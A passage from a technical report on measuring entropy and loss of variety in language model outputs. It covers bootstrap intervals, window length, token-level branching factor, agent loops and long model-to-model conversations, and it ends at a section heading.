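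De Gregorio and colleagues also tried adding the second term to the Miller-Madow estimate. For sequences with two categories and at least seven items, this gave the lowest bias of all ten estimators, but the estimates varied so much between samples that their total error was larger than that of NSB. NSB did best overall across the two kinds of test, but it ignores the order of the items, and its advantage depends on knowing the number of categories.

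Dependence also makes the shuffle test less reliable, because reordering a transcript's turns breaks up runs of the same move. The shuffled windows differ from one another less than real windows do, so an ordinary run late in the session can look like a significant decline. Shuffling blocks of consecutive turns, each longer than a typical run, reduces the problem.

### A bootstrap over whole sessions

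The safest way to handle dependence within sessions is to treat the session as the unit of resampling. *What and Whose Knowledge?* applies the same principle by resampling its 155 topics, rather than its millions of claims, to compute error bars. Suppose an experimenter has run eight independent sessions and wants to know how much entropy fell between the first and last windows. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in that drop as follows.

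1. Compute the entropy of the first and last window in every session, with the same estimator and the same number of responses, and subtract. Say the falls are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1, 1.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 bits. Their mean is 0.70.
2. Draw eight sessions at random with replacement, keeping each session's two windows together. One draw might be sessions 3, 3, 1, 8, 5, 2, 7 and 3.
3. Average the falls in that draw. Here the result is 0.45 bits.
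4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% interval, here roughly 0.3 to 1.1 bits.

With only eight sessions, this method gives an interval that is somewhat too narrow. The ordinary t-interval for the same eight falls in entropy runs from 0.2 to 1.2 bits. Both intervals exclude zero, but detecting a fall of a quarter of a bit would require many more sessions.

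Sessions that share an opening prompt may resemble one another. To draw conclusions about openings in general, the experimenter should resample the openings first, then the sessions within each.

A bootstrap measures scatter but does not correct bias, so an interval built on plug-in estimates can be narrow and still miss the true entropy. The procedure above suits averages of within-session values, but it works poorly for the entropy of responses pooled across sessions. In the earlier example of ten sessions stuck on different phrases, the pooled entropy was 3.32 bits. A resample of ten contains only six or seven different sessions on average, so its entropy averages 2.55 bits, and the 95% interval would exclude the observed value.

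### Choosing the window

Short windows tend to underestimate entropy, and long ones make it hard to tell when entropy changed. Suppose a model uses eight moves equally often for 75 turns, then only two of them equally often for the next 75. Its true entropy drops abruptly from 3 bits to 1. With windows of 50 turns, the middle window covers 25 turns from each half and has an entropy of 2.55 bits. This looks like a mild decline, although by the end of the window the model has used only two moves for 25 turns. Windows of ten turns locate the change to within ten turns, but their estimates in the first half average 2.39 bits instead of 3 and vary widely from window to window.

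Repetition from one turn to the next makes entropy estimates from short windows worse. De Gregorio and colleagues point out that a short sequence will often contain only one of two categories if each tends to persist. With two equally common moves and a 90% chance of repeating the last one, 39% of ten-turn windows contain only one of the moves, compared with fewer than 1% of fifty-turn windows. The estimated entropy of those windows is zero, even though the session as a whole is evenly split.

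An analyst can use the approximate bias to choose a starting window length. With eight possible moves, a window needs about 50 independent responses to keep the bias below 0.1 bits. Merging the moves into four broader categories reduces this to about 22, so an analyst who needs to find when a change happened can use coarser labels to shorten the window. If turns are dependent, the window needs to be longer in both cases.

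However, using a longer window means assuming that the model's behaviour stays the same within it. *Some statistical issues in estimating information in neural spike trains* (Vu, Yu and Kass, 2009) discusses how a distribution that shifts during a recording complicates estimates from nerve cells. A practical approach is to choose one window length before reading the transcripts, use it throughout, and also report results for a shorter and a longer window. Overlapping windows give a smoother curve but add no data, since neighbouring points share most of their responses.

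Running more sessions reduces the variance of each window's average but not its bias. The experimenter can avoid the trade-off at a few chosen turns by saving the history and sampling 50 or 100 continuations from it. These continuations are independent given that history, and all come from the same point in the session. If there are few possible actions and the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter may be able to calculate the entropy without sampling.

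## Using the model's own probabilities

Token-level entropy is the entropy of a model's probabilities for the next token. It has no small-sample bias because it is calculated from those probabilities instead of observed frequencies. But it only measures uncertainty about the next token, so it can't replace behavioural entropy.

### Token-level entropy and the branching factor

At position t of a response, the entropy is

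$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log_2 p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary, y₍<t₎ is the response so far, and x is all the input before the response, including any session history. The probabilities should be the ones the system samples from. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, which gives 0.32 bits. Some software reports probabilities before it applies the temperature, so the analyst should check which ones it reports.

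Averaging H over the tokens of a response gives its entropy rate, or entropy per token. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) converts this into an effective number of tokens called the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy.

The full calculation needs the whole distribution at every position, but there is a shortcut. The surprise of a sampled token, −log p, equals the entropy on average. For M long responses with lengths N₁ to N_M, the branching factor is therefore approximately

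$$B \approx \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_i}\ln P(y_i \mid x)\right)$$

This method requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Yang and Holtzman used 50 responses per prompt. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average surprise varied much less between responses once they were about 50 tokens long, so the method needs fewer samples when responses are long.

Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and match human preferences, greatly reduced the branching factor. At a temperature of 1, the branching factor averaged about 12 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and about 1.2 for the tuned version. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

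The tenfold gap depends on the task and the settings. On science and maths questions at a temperature of 0.6, the same two models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28. Lower temperatures concentrate the probabilities in both models, which makes the difference between them smaller.

A branching factor of 1.2 also allows many different texts. Over 100 tokens, it corresponds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, equally likely responses, which could all give the same advice, such as restarting the router.

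Yang and Holtzman suspected that tuning steers a model towards narrow paths that already exist in the base model. To test this, they had the base Llama-3-70B write most of each answer, but let a small tuned model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. The branching factor fell faster than when the base model wrote alone. Text in the context can therefore narrow a model's output without changing its weights. A session's history might do the same, although this experiment covered only single answers.

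### How entropy changes along a response

In most of Yang and Holtzman's tests, the branching factor fell as a response went on. Cheng and colleagues found that the entropy rate declined over the course of base models' responses but stayed steadier in tuned models' responses. This may be partly because a tuned model's entropy rate starts so low that it has little room to fall.

Their main concern is length, because tuning changes how long responses are as well as what they contain. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the token-level entropies of a response, including the uncertainty about whether to stop, and averages the totals over responses. They prove that this equals the joint entropy of the length N and the text Y, which splits into two parts:

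$$H(N, Y \mid X) = H(N \mid X) + H(Y \mid N, X)$$

The first part is uncertainty about length, and the second is uncertainty about the text once the length is known.

Dividing by length can give different results for the same model, depending on whether we average over responses or over tokens. Suppose half of a model's responses have 10 tokens at 2 bits per token, and half have 190 tokens at 0.5 bits per token. Averaging over responses gives 1.25 bits per token and a branching factor of 2.4. Averaging over tokens gives about 0.6 bits per token and a branching factor of 1.5, because most of the tokens are in the long responses.

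Cheng and colleagues also compared longer and shorter responses to the same prompt. In base models, longer responses often had less entropy per token. Tuning mostly moved the correlation between length and entropy per token from negative towards positive. After they controlled for length, task and model family, entropy per token was nearly three times as strongly correlated with diversity of meaning in tuned models as in base models. Token-level entropy may therefore be a better guide to behaviour in tuned models. But tuning generally lowered total entropy, so this is not evidence that tuned models are more varied.

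These comparisons cover single responses and do not follow a model from turn to turn. In a session, the analyst should compare the same token positions in early and late replies, such as the first 100 tokens of each, because a change in reply length could otherwise look like a change in entropy.

### Models and their training data

Some loss of variety may occur before alignment tuning. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three families of models with their training data. For prefixes of three to five tokens from that data, it compared the next two to four tokens in the data with those the models generated.

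Most prefixes have only one recorded continuation, so the researchers couldn't estimate an entropy for each prefix. They used a conditional version of the Vendi Score instead. Let K_X hold the similarities between n prefixes and K_Y those between their continuations. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives K_XY, which treats two examples as similar only if both their prefixes and their continuations are. With S for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, the score is

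$$\exp\left[S\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_{XY}\right)-S\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\right)\right]$$

Subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from the prefixes themselves.

| Model family | Training data | Sampling from the full probabilities | Sampling from the likeliest tokens | Always taking the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
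| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

*Effective number of continuations, from 20,000 examples.*

Every model scored below its training data under every sampling method. Even with sampling from the full probabilities, the shortfall was 8% to 12%, so cautious sampling settings can't explain all of it.

The gap between model and data is informative, but the absolute values are harder to interpret. A model that always takes the likeliest token has only one continuation for each prefix, so its Shannon conditional entropy is zero and its effective number is 1. The table gives 176 to 219 because the score also counts different continuations of similar prefixes as variety. Wu and Farnia note that their measure, unlike Shannon's, does not average separate entropies for each prefix. They also calculate it from generated text, without token probabilities. These scores therefore should not be subtracted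 from a token-level entropy.

### Progressive conditional surprise

An analyst who can't see a model's probabilities can use a second model to estimate how predictable its responses are. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains that the second model's average surprisal is an upper bound on the text's true conditional entropy, because an imperfect model predicts the text less well than the true distribution would. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses this approach to measure diversity. If earlier responses make later ones much easier to predict, the responses repeat one another.

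1. Collect n responses to the same prompt and put them after it in random order, labelled "Response A", "Response B" and so on.
2. Run a base model over the whole text once. Add up the surprise of the tokens in each response and divide by the response's length in bytes.
3. Repeat with other random orders, typically 25 to 100, and average the results for each position.

The surprise of the k-th response r_k, given the prompt p and the responses before it, is

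$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},p)}{\text{bytes in } r_k}$$

where θ is the reader's probability. The sequence a₁ to a_n is the progressive conditional surprise curve. Its last point equals the surprise of a response read alone minus the amount by which the other responses reduce it.

In a test with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, the curve fell from 0.80 bits per byte to 0.16 over ten paraphrases of one text. It fell from 0.78 to 0.31 for coherent responses in several formats, such as a recipe, a poem and a piece of code. For random characters it fell only slightly, from 7.18 to 6.68, so a ranking based on the last point alone would put noise as the most varied.

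To prevent this, Khoriaty and colleagues multiply the last point by a coherence term:

$$C = 2^{-\bar h}$$

Here h̄ is the average surprise per byte when the reader sees each response alone. The product was 0.05 for noise, 0.09 for the paraphrases and 0.19 for the coherent responses in several formats. A mixture of coherent and incoherent responses scored highest, at 0.41, which was not the intended result, so someone still has to read the responses.

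The researchers first tested the score on sets of five human-written responses, each set labelled as having high or low diversity. In much of this benchmark, a worker wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. On its best task, the score sorted 84.6% of the sets correctly with the best possible cut-off, compared with 89.7% for a measure based on sentence embeddings. It did worse than the embedding measure on all nine tasks, by 3.7% to 21.0%. Even these results may overstate its performance, because the researchers chose the formula after seeing how it performed on the whole benchmark.

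The second test is more independent because the formula was already fixed. It used ten responses per prompt from OLMo-2-7B after each of four stages of training, with the responses for each prompt cut to the same length in bytes. On 150 prompts from a standard set of instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after training on example answers, 0.286 after training on preferences and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. A smaller set of 39 prompts ranked the stages in the same order, and measures based on wording and embeddings also showed the decline.

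The score depends on which model is used as the reader. Placing a response in one format before a response in another reduced the surprise of the second by 1.9 bits on average for Qwen2.5-3B, but increased it by 3.7 bits for the smaller GPT-2. Curves from different readers are therefore not comparable. Scores from different numbers of responses are not comparable either, because the surprise keeps falling as the reader is given more examples, even when the responses are varied.

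The method assumes independent responses to one prompt and averages over their order. If the analyst fed a session to the reader in its real order, the curve would fall even if the model's variety never changed. It is better to score an early and a late window separately, with the same number of replies, equal lengths and each reply preceded by its own prompt. This comparison does not measure how far a transcript can be compressed given its history.

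### From entropy to repetition

Entropy sets a minimum on how often a model repeats itself, if each response is an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that two draws fall into the same category is the sum of the squared proportions, which is also the average value of pᵢ over draws from the distribution. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

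$$\log_2 \sum_i p_i^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -H$$

Raising 2 to the power of both sides gives

$$P(\text{same category}) = \sum_i p_i^2 \;\ge\; 2^{-H}$$

An entropy of 2 bits therefore implies at least a 25% chance that two responses match. Four equally common categories give exactly 25%, and any other distribution with the same entropy gives more. The session where the model mostly agreed had proportions of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.06 bits. That entropy implies at least a 48% chance of a match, and the actual chance is 59%.

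The bound is useful for broad categories but weak for exact wording. A 100-token response with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 26 bits of entropy, so the bound only guarantees that the chance of a word-for-word match is at least 1 in 83 million.

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same bound, in nats, to explain why some models persist with wrong answers. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on single answers to maths problems, then asked it to try again after each mistake. On nearly 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. Publicly available models also gave fewer distinct answers after this kind of training. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the proportion of distinct answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4%.

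The bound can't fully explain these repeats, because it assumes a fixed distribution. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, makes that assumption explicitly to treat a model as a source whose statistics never change. In a session, each reply alters the text the model reads next, so the distribution can change at every turn. If the proportions are pᵢ at one turn and qᵢ at the next, and the second draw depends on the first only through this change, the chance of a match is Σpᵢqᵢ. The chance is zero if the model avoids its previous answer.

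A model that works through a fixed list of ten suggestions has zero entropy at each turn given the history, yet it doesn't repeat itself for ten turns. Another model might choose at random among ten phrases at the first turn, with 3.32 bits of entropy and a minimum match rate of 10%, and then repeat its choice for the rest of the session.

Liu and colleagues recognise the distinction and prove that a model that can use the history can do at least as well as one that draws every answer afresh, because it can rule out its earlier mistakes. But their 70% could come from a narrow distribution, from copying the previous answer, or from both. Drawing five answers to the original question without the history would help separate these explanations. The bound still holds for two continuations drawn independently from the same saved history.

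### When token-level and behavioural entropy diverge

A model can be certain about each step of a varied plan, or uncertain about how to word the same advice, so the two kinds of entropy can each be high or low, giving four combinations.

| | Varied behaviour | Repetitive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **High token-level entropy** | Chooses among many different suggestions | Gives the same advice in unpredictable wording |
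| **Low token-level entropy** | Works through a fixed list of suggestions | Repeats one command exactly |

In terminal agents, which work by typing commands, token-level entropy can fall before the behaviour becomes repetitive. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, calculated an entropy for each action from its token probabilities. They report that this entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began repeating identical or equivalent actions. Their warning system uses a Mann-Whitney U test to check whether the values in a sliding window of recent actions tend to rank below those from runs without loops.

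They also tried to break the loops. Raising the temperature when needed reduced the loop rate of Klear-8B-SFT from 26.7% to 22.9%, and summarising the history reduced it to 24.5%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the rate fell from 13.7% to 8.2% with the higher temperature and to 9.6% with summarising. Summarising changes what the agent reads without making its sampling more random, so the accumulated history probably contributes to the loops. However, most of Klear's loops remained under both methods.

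*TIDE* (2026) also found markedly lower action entropy during agents' loops than at other steps, and attributes most loops to over-confidence. Low entropy within a loop is weaker evidence than a fall beforehand, because once the same command appears several times in the context, the model may assign it a high probability just by copying the pattern. If entropy also declines as successful runs get longer, the fall before a loop should be compared with entropy at the same stage of those runs.

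Entropy instead rose with repeated failures in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. In the experiment, Qwen3.5-4B had a command tool that always returned the same error. Without intervention, the model averaged 33 attempts per task and gave up on 8% of tasks. With a first-person message that acknowledged the difficulty and said it was fine to stop, it averaged 27 attempts and gave up on 36%. Technical advice left both figures almost unchanged.

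The rise is partly a matter of definition, because an episode counted as functional collapse only after at least five attempts and with entropy at least 1.5 standard deviations above baseline. A model that confidently repeated the same command would not have met the entropy condition. Still, the model met both conditions in 44 of the 50 tasks under two separate interventions. The main behavioural measures, the number of attempts and the rate of giving up, don't show how varied the attempts were.

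An alarm for low token-level entropy could therefore flag the terminal agents but miss the model with the broken tool, so the analyst also needs to label the actions.

### Recovering the probability of an action

The probability of an action is the total probability of every text that leads to it. An agent might choose to search a website through thousands of different explanations and commands, too many to add up their probabilities. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Mini-Psych-Agent* by making each action a single token.

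Their agents performed 25 psychological tasks, such as choosing between decks of cards with different payoffs. The agents had to answer with a number for the chosen action, with no reasoning beforehand. The researchers later submitted every saved request again with the same context and settings, and asked for the five most likely tokens at the position of that number. They added the probabilities of tokens that meant the same action, such as "1" with and without a leading space, then rescaled the totals over the valid actions:

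$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{q(a)}{\sum_{a'} q(a')}$$

Here q(a) is the total probability of the tokens for action a. Suppose the tokens for action 0 have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, the token for action 1 has 0.20, and invalid tokens have a total probability of 0.10. Dividing 0.70 and 0.20 by their sum, 0.90, gives recovered probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, with an entropy of 0.76 bits.

The calculation would be exact with the complete distribution from the original run. Cao and colleagues call theirs approximate because they saw only five tokens per position and got DeepSeek's probabilities from another provider's copy of the same model version. The errors appear small. The agent's original action was missing from the returned tokens in only 0.01% of decisions. Across 180,244 decisions in 20 tasks, they also compared the average entropy with the average surprise of the actions the agents took.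 The two differed by less than 0.05 nats in 18 tasks for Qwen3.8 Flash and 16 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Each recovered distribution gives the entropy of the next action for one history. Averaging these values estimates conditional entropy without sampling dozens of continuations from every saved state. For DeepSeek, the average was 0.436 nats with no memory of earlier rounds and 0.263 nats with the full history, which correspond to an effective number of actions of 1.55 and 1.30. Every memory scheme lowered the entropy of both models.

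Some of this narrowing was useful, because memory also improved average performance on tasks with a correct choice. But it was not always useful. In one two-stage game, DeepSeek agents with memory and most GPT-5.6 Luna agents with memory repeated their first choice after a reward 81% to 99% of the time, even when the goal had reversed. Human participants did so 25% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna returned no token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't calculate its action entropy. They instead scored how likely its actions were under a network trained on human choices, and this score rose with memory. But an agent can raise the score either by choosing more as people do or by picking the most common human choice every time. For DeepSeek and Qwen, lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the rise under three of the four memory schemes. Without token probabilities, they couldn't calculate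 this share for GPT-5.6 Luna.

A provider that reveals only the top five tokens causes a milder problem. If those five cover 90% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000, the hidden 10% could add between 0.3 bits to the entropy, if it belongs to one token, and 2 bits, if it is spread evenly. The uncertainty hardly matters for a choice between two numbered actions, but it can matter for open-ended text.

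When a provider hides all probabilities, the experimenter can still repeatedly sample continuations from a saved history. The main drawback is that sampling often misses rare actions. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of never appearing in 50 continuations, whereas a list of token probabilities could show it after a single request. The experimenter can also still compute progressive conditional surprise, which needs only the text of the responses and a second model whose probabilities are available.

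## What happens when models talk to each other for many turns

When models talk only to each other, no new information enters the session, so any variety has to come from the models themselves. Three studies have followed such conversations for between 20 turns and 1,000 rounds. All three found that the conversations became less varied, but in different ways. In the longest sessions, the vocabulary kept growing but the meaning stopped changing. In a set of short debates, the wording became more repetitive while the meaning stayed varied. In the third study, most conversations ended with both models repeating the same phrase.

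### A thousand rounds with no topic

The main experiment by Kong and colleagues used five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model had three sessions of 1,000 rounds, with three copies of the model in each session. The prompt placed the copies in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and let them do whatever they wanted. In every round the copies spoke in random order, and a separate model read each message to decide who should receive it.

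The researchers cut each session into ten-round intervals, computed an embedding for the text of each interval, and tracked four measures:

- cumulative vocabulary
- distance from the opening, the cosine distance between an interval and the first interval of the same session
- step size, the cosine distance between an interval and the one before it
- distance between sessions, the average cosine distance between sessions of the same model at the same interval

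Vocabulary grew throughout the sessions, but distance from the opening rose quickly and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220). In the second half of the sessions it rose by 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sessions of the same model also stayed fairly close to one another. Kong and colleagues call this combination "semantic collapse".

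However, distance from the opening and entropy are different measures, and they can move in opposite directions. If a session covers the same eight ideas equally in every interval, its distance from the opening is zero, but its entropy is 3 bits throughout. If a session covers one idea in the first interval and a second, unrelated idea in all the others, its distance from the opening is large, but the entropy of each interval is zero.

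Levelling off doesn't show that the range of ideas is narrowing either. If the models draw afresh on the same wide range of ideas in every interval, each later interval will be about equally far from the first, so the curve will be flat from the second interval onwards.

The researchers checked that their distances reflect meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances, and their ratings correlated with distance at −0.86 and −0.72. This supports using the measure to compare two intervals, but not to judge how much variety there is within one.

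### How large the loss was

The Vendi Score, which measures variety within a stretch of text, fell only slightly. Kong and colleagues divided each session into an early, a middle and a late third, cut the text into blocks of 16 tokens, and repeatedly drew ten blocks at random from each third. The normalised score averaged 0.716 in the early third and 0.696 in the late third. Ten blocks therefore counted as 7.16 distinct items at first and 6.96 later, a loss of about 0.04 bits.

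In this test, blocks of 16 tokens were nearly as varied at the end as at the beginning, but that may understate the narrowing. A block that size is about half a sentence, too short to contain most ideas, and two fragments of the same argument can look quite different.

A topic model gives stronger evidence of a loss. It groups words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. With 20 topics, the entropy of the mixture in a ten-round interval fell from 1.08 bits in the first 100 rounds to 0.57 bits in the last 100, and the effective number of topics fell from 2.4 to 1.6. The decline appeared in all 60 combinations of six topic counts and ten random starts, and persisted after adjustment for interval length.

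The average difference between the topic mixtures of neighbouring intervals fell from 0.165 to 0.103, where 0 means identical mixtures. A model that covered its topics one at a time, in depth, would also have low topic entropy in each interval without repeating itself, but its mixture should change a good deal from one interval to the next. The models were covering fewer topics at once and moving between topics less. Of the study's results, this is the closest to a fall in behavioural entropy.

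The comparison with Reddit shows how much of the models' narrowness was there from the start. Kong and colleagues had four models discuss six questions from the forum r/AskReddit in groups of three, then compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human replies. Within each stretch of 2,000 tokens, 20 chunks of text counted as 11.2 distinct items in the human discussions and 5.0 in the models'.

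Between the early and late parts of these discussions, the models lost only about 0.3 of an item, while the human discussions gained about 0.5. The gap between people and models was about twenty times as large as the models' decline. In this report's terms, most of the gap is mode collapse and only a small part is diversity collapse. Some of it also reflects the number of people in a Reddit thread. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference in normalised scores from 0.313 to 0.225, with a wide confidence interval (0.134 to 0.465).

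A larger comparison used 2,000 Reddit threads and measured how far each message was from the first. At the second message, the distance was 0.690 for people and 0.283 for the topic-free model sessions. By the 92nd message, it was 0.748 and 0.458. The models stayed closer to their opening message than people did, but their distance from it grew more (by 0.175, compared with 0.058). The human curve was nearly flat, though those threads would not usually be described as collapsed, so a flat curve alone does not show collapse. Message length explains some of the difference between people and models, because adjusting for it cut the average gap from 0.327 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

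### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues next tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in sessions of 200 rounds with three sessions per model. In six, they changed the settings or the text the models read: temperature, output limit, a decoding method that steers away from earlier text, removal of the long-term memory, a more varied selection of memories, and the prompt. In the other seven, they changed the models or the surrounding system. They mixed different models in one session, used versions with fewer safety restrictions, and changed a model's internal activations to make it agree less readily. They also trained a model to be more diverse, varied the number of copies from one to ten, switched to other software frameworks, and inserted random material every 30 rounds.

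Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. But distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini, and distance between sessions fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

At a temperature of 2, though, much of the text was gibberish that mixed languages, fragments of code and invented words. An embedding model probably gives similar embeddings to any two long stretches of random words, so the distances may be tiny because the text contained hardly any ideas, rather than because the models kept returning to the same one. Kong and colleagues caution against concluding that higher temperatures reduce diversity in general. The text usually moved furthest from the opening at intermediate temperatures.

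Some prompts increased diversity for individual models, but none did so consistently. One told the models to treat their memory as a blacklist and to change at least three things in every message, such as the topic, setting or format. Another gave the three copies the biographies of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A third set up a brainstorming session in which one copy was to propose ideas, another to criticise them, and the third to prevent early agreement.

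Training for diversity had a large effect, but it did little to keep the models changing throughout the session. At each step, a version of Qwen-7B wrote six candidate messages and received a higher reward for those further from the recent rounds, the start of the session and the other copies' messages. Distance from the opening rose by 0.403. Measured from the second interval instead of the first, the rise was only 0.094 and no longer significant, so the models had made one early jump and then changed little. The distance between sessions rose by 0.259.

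Both figures are explained by what the models wrote in the transcripts, where they had fallen into repeating nonsense that differed from session to session. This is a real case of sessions each getting stuck on a different phrase, so that comparing sessions shows variety that no single session contains.

The results leave open whether some intervention could restore variety. With three sessions per model and a correction for many comparisons, the tests could easily miss a moderate improvement. The two main outcomes were distance from the opening and distance between sessions, so they would not have detected an intervention that widened the range of ideas within every interval without moving the average. Kong and colleagues also point out that they tested only one version of each kind of intervention.

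### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping assigned each debate one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty. In self-play, conversations on the same topic began close together in embedding space and then separated by model. At the last turn, the average squared distance from one model's responses to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the first model's own responses across topics.

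These end regions have been called "attractor-like", but responses to different topics did not become more alike in every model. The spread of responses across topics fell to 60% of its first-turn value for Gemini Flash and 63% for GPT-4o mini. It rose by 31% to 51% for GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku and Nemotron. The late responses of those four models had a recognisable style, even though they varied more from topic to topic than the early ones.

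The models' wording became more repetitive. The word entropy of responses fell steadily from turn to turn, and ROUGE-L overlap between consecutive turns rose. The overlap settled between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but reached only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. But the similarity in meaning between a model's consecutive turns stayed flat or fell, and conversations kept drifting from their opening statement. Ko and Geiping interpret this as the models reusing words while continuing to express different content.

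Some of the transcripts are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging compliments, with hardly any argument left. GPT-4.1 nano ended up restating one sentiment about responsible citizenship in nearly identical words, and Nemotron repeated slogans word for word.

A judge model divided every turn among eight conversational moves: rebuttal, counter-evidence, reframing, concession, analogy, elaboration, comments on the conversation itself, and pleasantries. Ko and Geiping report each model's average shares for turns 1–3 and turns 18–20. Applying Shannon's formula to those averages gives the following entropies.

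| Model | Turns 1–3 (bits) | Turns 18–20 (bits) | Most common move in turns 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.41 | 1.64 | Pleasantries, 51% |
| Claude Haiku | 2.63 | 1.99 | Comments on the conversation, 48% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.50 | 2.05 | Pleasantries, 43% |
| Nemotron | 2.27 | 2.00 | Elaboration, 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.55 | 2.33 | Elaboration, 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.59 | 2.39 | Elaboration, 44% |

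The entropy of moves fell for all six models. It fell most for GPT-4o mini, whose effective number of moves dropped from 5.3 to 3.1. These falls are larger than the 0.04-bit fall that Kong and colleagues found with the Vendi Score, but the categories are too different to compare the figures directly.

The averages pool many debates, so they can't show whether each debate narrowed by the same amount. They also depend on a single judge model. Part of the fall is expected, because models have less to rebut when a debate ends in agreement. Across all the debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1.

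### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Kong and colleagues | Ko and Geiping |
|---|---|---|
| Task | None | Debate on a set topic |
| Speakers | Three copies of one model | Two copies, or two different models |
| Length | 1,000 rounds | 20 turns |
| Unit of measurement | All the text from ten rounds | One response |
| Wording | Total vocabulary grows | Word entropy per response falls |
| Meaning | Distance from the opening levels off | Distance from the opening statement grows |

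The results for wording are compatible. A running total of different words can never fall, and it grows even in a very repetitive session as long as a new word appears now and then. The rate of new words did fall in the long sessions, from 4.7 per 100 tokens in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200. But word entropy per response can fall as soon as responses become more formulaic, and it also tends to fall when they become shorter. One of the debates between copies of Claude Opus ended in replies such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

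Differences in session length explain much of the apparent conflict between the findings on meaning. The 1,000-round sessions contained about 69 messages per ten-round interval, while a 20-turn debate has at most 40. A whole debate would therefore fit inside the first interval of a long session, which Kong and colleagues treat as the starting point. Their curve rises early and flattens later. The drift that Ko and Geiping observed may correspond to this early rise, and longer debates might level off too.

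Averaging also makes long stretches of text look more alike than single replies. Suppose two intervals contain m replies each, and every pair of replies, within an interval or between the two, has similarity s. The averages of the two intervals then have similarity

$$\frac{ms}{1+(m-1)s}$$

With s at 0.5 and 30 replies per interval, this comes to 0.97. Single replies are 0.5 apart, but the interval averages are only 0.03 apart. Embedding a long document should have a similar effect, though it is not exactly the same as averaging its parts.

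The published distances fit this explanation. In the topic-free sessions, the distance from the opening was 0.458 for single messages at the 92nd position and 0.192 for ten-round intervals late in the session. The two measurements cover somewhat different sets of models and stages of the session, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Even so, Ko and Geiping would probably have reported less movement if they had measured ten rounds at a time.

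The task also matters. A debate starts from a specific statement and a disagreement, so the models have something to drift away from. Three copies of a model in an empty space start with whatever the model tends to say without instructions, which may already be close to where they will end up.

The studies do agree that models keep their own character in long sessions instead of converging on a common way of talking. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of the five models had written a message. Over 1,000 rounds, it assigned the correct model an average probability between 0.72 and 0.99, where chance is 0.20.

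The simplest way to explain the remaining differences would be to apply both sets of measures to the same transcripts. If individual replies from the 1,000-round sessions also stopped drifting after the first few intervals, session length would be the main explanation. If they kept drifting while the interval averages stayed the same, the main explanation would be averaging.

### Exact loops and the "bliss" state

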